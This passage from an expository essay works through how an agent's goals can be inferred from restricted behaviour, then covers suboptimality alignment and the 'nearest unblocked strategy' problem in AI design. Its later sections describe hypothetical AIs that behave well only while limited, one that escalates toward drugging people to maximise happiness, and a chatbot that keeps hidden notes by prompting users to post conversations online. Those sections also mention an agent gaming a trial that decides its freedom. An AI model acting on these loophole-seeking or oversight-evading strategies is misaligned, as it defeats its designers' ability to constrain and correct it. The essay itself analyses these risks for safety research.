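But a group also needs a reason to remove a limit, and exploring on paper can provide one by showing how much is lost by keeping it. A designer who has to keep y at 0 in the worked example can't use y = 0.1, but can still calculate that it would add 0.29 and tell whoever set the rule.

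An imposed limit can lead people to explore. When a strike took options away from commuters, some of them found a better route than the one they had chosen freely.

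## What restricted behaviour reveals about an agent's goal

London commuters' travel records don't show which routes they would choose from a longer list. Anyone who tries to infer a goal from restricted behaviour has this problem, and it becomes serious if the restriction might not last.

### Two agents that behave alike

Suppose an agent called Una maximises the objective from the worked example,

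f(x, y) = 10 − (x − 3)² − (y − x)²,

and an agent called Dan maximises f − 6y. As long as y stays at 0, the extra term is zero and they value every available point equally. Both choose x = 1.5, where each of their objectives is 5.5, and both would give the same answer to any question about two points on the line.

Once y is free, Una moves to (3, 3). The slope of Dan's objective in y is −2(y − x) − 6, which is zero when y = x − 3. Substituting this into the slope in x, −2(x − 3) + 2(y − x), gives −2x, which is zero at x = 0. So Dan moves to (0, −3), where his own objective is 10 but f is −8.

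Any objective that equals f on the line y = 0 leads to the same behaviour there, whatever its values elsewhere, so −6y could be replaced by any other term that is zero on the line. Behaviour on the line is therefore compatible with every possible preference about y.

An observer who knew how much Una and Dan would each give up for the freedom to choose y still couldn't tell which way each would change y, because both would gain 4.5. Watching them at other values of y isn't enough if someone else picks those values. With y held at c, both choose x = (3 + c)/2, because the −6y term doesn't depend on x. The observer learns how the best x changes with y, but not which y either agent prefers.

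A single choice between two values of y would tell Una and Dan apart, because moving from (1.5, 0) to (1.5, 0.1) raises Una's objective by 0.29 and lowers Dan's by 0.31.

Without such a choice, an observer can still learn how an agent ranks the points on the line, and the agent's mistakes help. Suppose the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the option's value. It then picks x = 1, where the value is 5, about 61% as often as x = 1.5. The observer can calculate differences in value from these frequencies, but only for points the agent could have picked.

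Predictions about y have to come from assumptions about the form of the objective. If the observer knows that the objective is 10 − (x − a)² − (y − x)² for some a, the best x on the line is a/2, so a must be 3 and the agent will move to (3, 3). If the observer instead assumes 10 − (x − a)² − y², the same behaviour implies that a is 1.5 and the agent will stay where it is.

### What removing an option can reveal

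Economists call the inference of preferences from choices *revealed preference*. The standard rule is that someone who chooses A when B is available prefers A to B. The rule fails if the person never noticed B. Without some assumption about what people notice, any choices fit any preferences, because the person might have overlooked every option except the one they chose.

In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) make the fairly weak assumption that removing an option a person wasn't considering doesn't change which options the person considers. They write Γ(S) for the options considered when the available options are S, and call Γ an *attention filter* if it has this property.

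This is reasonable for people who don't know that an option exists or that they are missing anything, since they won't notice when it disappears. It also holds for people who deliberately decide which options are worth inspecting, unless they learn something from the list of options itself. It can fail if a shelf is so crowded that removing one unnoticed product makes another easier to see.

Under this assumption, if a person chooses a, and removing b changes the choice, then the person prefers a to b. The choice can change only if the person now considers different options, which happens only if they had been considering b. So they must have chosen a over b. The rule doesn't apply to removing a itself, because the choice then has to change.

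For example, suppose a diner chooses

- apple pie from a menu of apple, berry and cherry,
- apple from apple and berry,
- berry from berry and cherry, and
- cherry from apple and cherry.

Under standard theory, the diner is irrational because the last three choices form a cycle. The choices still reveal that the diner prefers apple to berry, because removing berry from the full menu changes the choice from apple to cherry. Cherry could rank anywhere. The diner may like it best but overlook it whenever berry is on the menu, or may like it least and have overlooked apple on the last menu.

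The rule can even contradict what the choices seem to show. Suppose a customer likes products A, B, C and D in that order but visits only the front aisle of a shop, which holds two products. C and D always go in front if they are in stock, B and D are too bulky to share an aisle, and A goes in front only if there is room left. D therefore keeps B out of the front aisle whenever D is in stock, so the customer never buys B then, and buys D when those are the only two products in stock. These choices suggest that the customer prefers D to B, although the customer likes B more.

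When A, B, C and D are all in stock, the customer buys C. Without D, the customer buys B, and without C and D, the customer buys A. The first change shows that the customer prefers C to D, and the second shows that the customer prefers B to C. So the customer must prefer B to D, which is correct.

Choices can also refute the model. If the rule implies that someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no single ranking combined with an attention filter can explain the choices.

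The rule depends on choices that look inconsistent. When someone's choices are consistent, removing an option they didn't choose never changes their choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that their method then reveals nothing, because the person may be maximising a stable preference with full attention or may never consider anything except what they choose. This is true of Una and Dan, whose choices stay the same when any point other than (1.5, 0) is removed from the line. An observer can infer more with other evidence, such as eye-tracking, or with stronger assumptions. For instance, if people always consider at least two options, their choices from pairs reveal their whole ranking.

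### Wrong assumptions about an agent's options

A robot that learns what people want by watching them must make an assumption about what else they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when this assumption is wrong. In its opening example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

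More data can make this error worse. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy packet at 1 and the plain one at 0, or the reverse. If the robot knew that the shopper saw only one packet, it would learn nothing from the purchase. If it assumes a Boltzmann-rational choice between the two, each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds that the shopper prefers it by e, about 2.7. One purchase raises the probability from 50% to 73%, and five raise it to more than 99%.

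Freedman and colleagues simulated a person and a robot on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. The person demonstrated the best path open to them. The robot inferred from this path how much the person minded lava and long journeys, and then planned its own path. The robot's *regret* is how much less true reward it earned than a robot that knew the person's real options. Regret can be negative, because a wrong assumption about those options sometimes makes the robot more confident of the person's true preferences.

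The errors fall into five classes. In the table, "best path" means the best of the paths that are open to the person or that the robot thinks are open. Each row covers 24 runs.

| Could the person take the best path? | Robot's list of the person's options | Average regret | Highest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | too short | 0.04 | not given |
| yes | too long | −0.04 | not given |
| yes | some missing, some extra | −0.001 | 1.17 |
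| no | too long | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| no | some missing, some extra | 2.06 | 24.73 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The average in the last row is imprecise because one run accounts for half the total.

The averages in the top two rows are exact opposites. Suppose the person would demonstrate the same path from either of two lists. The robot's regret from assuming the long list when the short one is correct is then exactly the negative of its regret from the reverse mistake. If both mistakes are equally likely, the regrets cancel on average, but either mistake can still matter in a particular case, since the regret had a standard deviation of 0.49. The two mistakes are probably not equally likely with people who overlook things, because the robot's list will then usually be too long.

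The severe errors occur when the person's choice is the worst path on the robot's list. In one example, the person could choose only between two long paths through lava and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that path and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the other path the person could have taken. The robot concluded that the person wanted a long journey and as much lava as possible.

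An observer of Una can make the same mistake. Suppose Una is at (1.5, 0) because y is fixed, but the observer thinks she could have chosen y = 0, 1 or 2. For Una, those points are worth 5.5, 7.5 and 7.5, so she seems to have picked the worst. For Dan, they are worth 5.5, 1.5 and −4.5, so the same choice would be the best. An observer who starts with even odds and assumes Boltzmann-rational choice will be 94% confident that Una is Dan.

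Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options, so that the person's real alternatives are less likely to be missing. If Una's observer adds (1.4, 0) and (1.6, 0) to the list, the 94% improves to 86%, but the observer still favours the wrong agent.

A list with too many paths can also cause regret by itself. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list had one extra path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. Including that path led to a regret of 0.67, almost three times the average for lists that were too long and contained a path better than any the person could take.

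### Inferring a goal and a limit together

An observer can try to infer an agent's limits along with its goal, instead of assuming what its options were. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) treats agents as planners that search only a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) infers both the agent's reward and the amount of computation available to it, in tasks such as navigating a maze.

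An agent's restricted behaviour can reveal its goal if the limit sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't. Suppose an agent in a maze always collects coins within five steps but walks past coins that are farther away. A search limited to five steps explains this better than indifference to coins does. If every coin were eight steps away, both explanations would predict the same behaviour.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) take the goal as known and infer what the agent ignores. Their simplest task is a small driving game. Reaching the destination earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the game. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4.

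A driver who considers everything when planning avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drives over the first patch but not the second, and one with a strong tendency drives over both, at the risk of hitting parked cars. An observer who assumed that the last driver had considered everything might conclude that this driver doesn't much mind hitting parked cars.

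Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to ignore ice, cones and parked cars, and tried to recover those tendencies from 125 drives each. They estimated a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. In their model, drivers are more likely to attend to an object if ignoring it would have serious consequences. A parked car is so dangerous that drivers usually attend to it whatever their tendency, so the tendency rarely affects their driving. The most dangerous biases can therefore be the hardest to detect. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to real traffic scenes, but the drivers there were trained programs rather than people.

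Another approach is to watch an agent in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that if actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes across the environments, the inferred reward will also work in new ones, even if the observer can't determine the agent's reward exactly. The example of Una and Dan shows that the environments have to differ in the right way. Holding y at 0, then 1, then 2 creates three environments, but the agents can't change y in any of them.

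Most of this theory also assumes that the agent makes mistakes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if an expert is slightly wrong about the goal, the reward inferred from the expert's behaviour carries over to new environments about as well as the expert does. But its results exclude experts who never act at random, because identifying the reward depends on that randomness.

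An agent may also discover new options while someone is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods which allow for human error assume that the person's policy stays fixed, and it studies agents that are still learning. A change in behaviour can help reveal an agent's preferences. For example, the seaweed farmers who changed their pods after seeing the tables showed that they hadn't been mixing sizes by preference.

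If none of this is possible, an observer can still ask which actions are consistent with the evidence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines this question for AI systems whose environment changes, when their past behaviour leaves the observer uncertain about their picture of the world. If the observer has seen an agent only on the line y = 0 and assumes nothing about its objective, the agent might go anywhere.

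### When the options widen

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers trained systems that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own. Training selects such a system for its results, so its goal may differ from the one its designers intended. The paper uses the term *suboptimality alignment* for cases where a system with the wrong goal behaves as intended because of some limit or error in its reasoning.

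Their example is a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans well and scores highly in training. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it no longer has a reason to clean. In another example, which they consider perhaps more realistic, a system can achieve its goal by a simple strategy that suits the designers or by a complicated one that doesn't. It behaves well until it has run for long enough to find the complicated one.

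In suboptimality alignment, a system with the wrong goal behaves well because of its mistakes. A system that has the right goal but makes mistakes doesn't qualify. Dan is suboptimality aligned if the designers want to maximise f and he knows only the points with y = 0. He scores 5.5, the highest possible score on that line, and no test on the line would reveal a problem. When he discovers y, his score falls to −8.

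A system with the right goal would use its new options to do better, as Una does when her score rises from 5.5 to 10. But a wrong goal doesn't always lead to worse results. Suppose the system maximises f + ay for some number a. Setting both slopes to zero shows that, once free, it moves to (3 + a/2, 3 + a), where f is 10 − a²/2.

| System's objective | Choice with y fixed at 0 | Choice with y free | f with y free |
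| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f (Una) | (1.5, 0) | (3, 3) | 10 |
| f − y | (1.5, 0) | (2.5, 2) | 9.5 |
| f − 3y | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 5.5 |
| f − 6y (Dan) | (1.5, 0) | (0, −3) | −8 |
| f + 4y | (1.5, 0) | (5, 7) | 2 |

Lifting the restriction improves the result by the designers' measure whenever a is between −3 and 3. A sudden change in behaviour doesn't prove that a system has the wrong goal, because Una's behaviour changes more than that of the system with f − y. A system that doesn't change at all, such as the one with f − 3y, may still have the wrong goal.

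Widening the options gradually would expose some wrong goals but not others. If the designers let y vary between −0.1 and 0.1, Dan chooses −0.1 and f falls to about 5.2. The system whose goal is f + 4y chooses 0.1, as Una would. As its limit rises further, f rises to 10 at y = 3, then falls back to 5.5 at y = 6.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that wrong goals are likely when many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does. A system whose goal is to press the button behaves the same as one whose goal is to light the lamp. They infer that most systems that do well in training would have a goal other than the intended one. That seems right as a count of possible goals, but it doesn't follow that most such systems would do harm. Almost every value of a is wrong, yet many are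 close enough to zero to be harmless. How often training produces values far from zero is an empirical question.

*(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, which its author describes as a student's critical reading of Hubinger and colleagues, states the conditions more explicitly. The system must have a strategy that is better for its own goal but worse for the intended one, and it must switch to that strategy once it gains new knowledge or powers. The author thinks these conditions are the hardest to meet and couldn't think of a truly catastrophic example.

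In one of the essay's stories, a city trains a system to speed up traffic by controlling the lights. The system learns to shorten queues at red lights. When it also gains control of the road signs, it sends drivers on long detours that shorten the queues but lengthen journeys. The author admits that the city would presumably keep measuring travel times and correcting the system, which weakens the story. Suboptimality alignment does the most damage if the harm comes before anyone can measure it, or if the system has stopped learning from feedback.

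As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests suboptimality alignment directly. The essay suggests training a small system in an environment with several possible goals and then giving it a new ability, but reports no results. The nearest natural example may be the human taste for sugar and fat, which the essay also discusses. This taste helped our ancestors survive when such food was scarce, but harms people's health now that it is plentiful.

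*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides experimental evidence that more search can change what a trained system does. It studied an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. In some levels, pushing a box straight onto its target blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. To solve levels with longer corridors, the agent needed more "thinking steps" before acting, as one would expect if it used them to look further ahead. The extra search improved the results by the designers' measure, as Una's did, but the experiment wasn't designed to test an agent with the wrong goal.

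A researcher could test the theory by giving an agent a known wrong goal, limiting its search until it behaves well, and then removing the limit to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This wouldn't measure how often ordinary training produces a wrong goal, which is the main point in dispute.

The essay also suggests giving systems more simulated abilities in training than they will have in use. If y varied during training, Dan would score badly at once, and training would correct him or select a different system. This works only for dimensions the designers think to simulate.

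### Forbidding an option

If a system finds a harmful option, its designers may forbid that option. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an online Arbital article presenting an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, argues that the system will then tend to choose the most similar option still allowed.

The article describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out their rubbish, because it can't yet think of anything more effective. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. When they penalise every known drug, it starts to design a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to build a separate machine for the job, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin. Eventually it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their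 own opiates.

The worked example shows why a maximiser behaves like this. Suppose the designers forbid Una to choose any point less than 1 unit from (3, 3). Her best permitted point must be on the edge of the forbidden circle, because f would have to be flat at a best point anywhere else, and it is flat only at (3, 3). She therefore picks either about (2.47, 2.15) or about (3.53, 3.85), where f is 9.62. A penalty above 0.38 for entering the circle would have the same effect as the ban, and raising it to a million wouldn't push her any farther away.

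A system with several good options may switch to a different one if the ban is broad enough. Suppose it maximises the two-peaked function g, and the designers forbid everything within a distance r of the higher peak. The best point on the edge of the forbidden region is worth 9 − r². The system stays on that edge until r exceeds about 2.24, then jumps to the other peak, which is worth 4.

According to Arbital, the problem arises when a system searches for whatever best achieves its goal, the space of options is too rich for anyone to check, and the designers can't state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet these conditions, because if a player dislikes the centre square, one can check the other eight and confirm that none of them serves the same purpose. The article also notes that people and companies often respond to a new law by doing something that barely complies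 with it.

A commenter named Paul largely agreed but doubted that the problem would matter much. To him, a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions looked "totally doomed" for many other reasons, and he expected sensible designers to build something else. The article's author suspected that other designs would also end up maximising something over a rich space of options.

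An agent forbidden only from a region can settle just outside it, but forbidding a whole dimension removes all the close substitutes at once, provided that they all depend on that dimension. If Dan has to keep y at 0, he can't settle near (0, −3), because every point there has a y well below zero. He has to stay at (1.5, 0).

The rule fails if another variable can substitute for the restricted one. Suppose Dan's objective depends only on x and the sum y + z, where z is a third variable. If y has to be 0, he sets z to −3 and does exactly as well as before. In Arbital's story, hiring people to give out heroin corresponds to z.

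A rule that lists what may vary is safer than one that lists what may not. The rule "only x may change" stops Dan from using z even if the designers have never heard of z, while "y must be 0" doesn't. Arbital similarly recommends letting an AI use only approved kinds of strategy, rather than any kind that isn't forbidden.

It can be hard to make sure that only x changes, because an agent's restricted actions can still change other things. For example, a chatbot that can only write text and search the web may have a way to keep notes after a conversation ends. As *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment* points out, it could write something that leads a user to post the conversation online, where it could find the text later.

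Restricting a dimension also gives up any benefit a well-meaning system could have produced by using it. The designers get 5.5 from either agent with y fixed, but 10 from Una or −8 from Dan with y free. If the agent must be one of these two, freeing y has the higher expected value only if the designers are more than 75% sure that they have Una. They could first let y vary by 0.1, which would identify Dan at a loss of about 0.3, as long as he doesn't know that his behaviour in the trial will decide how much freedom he gets.
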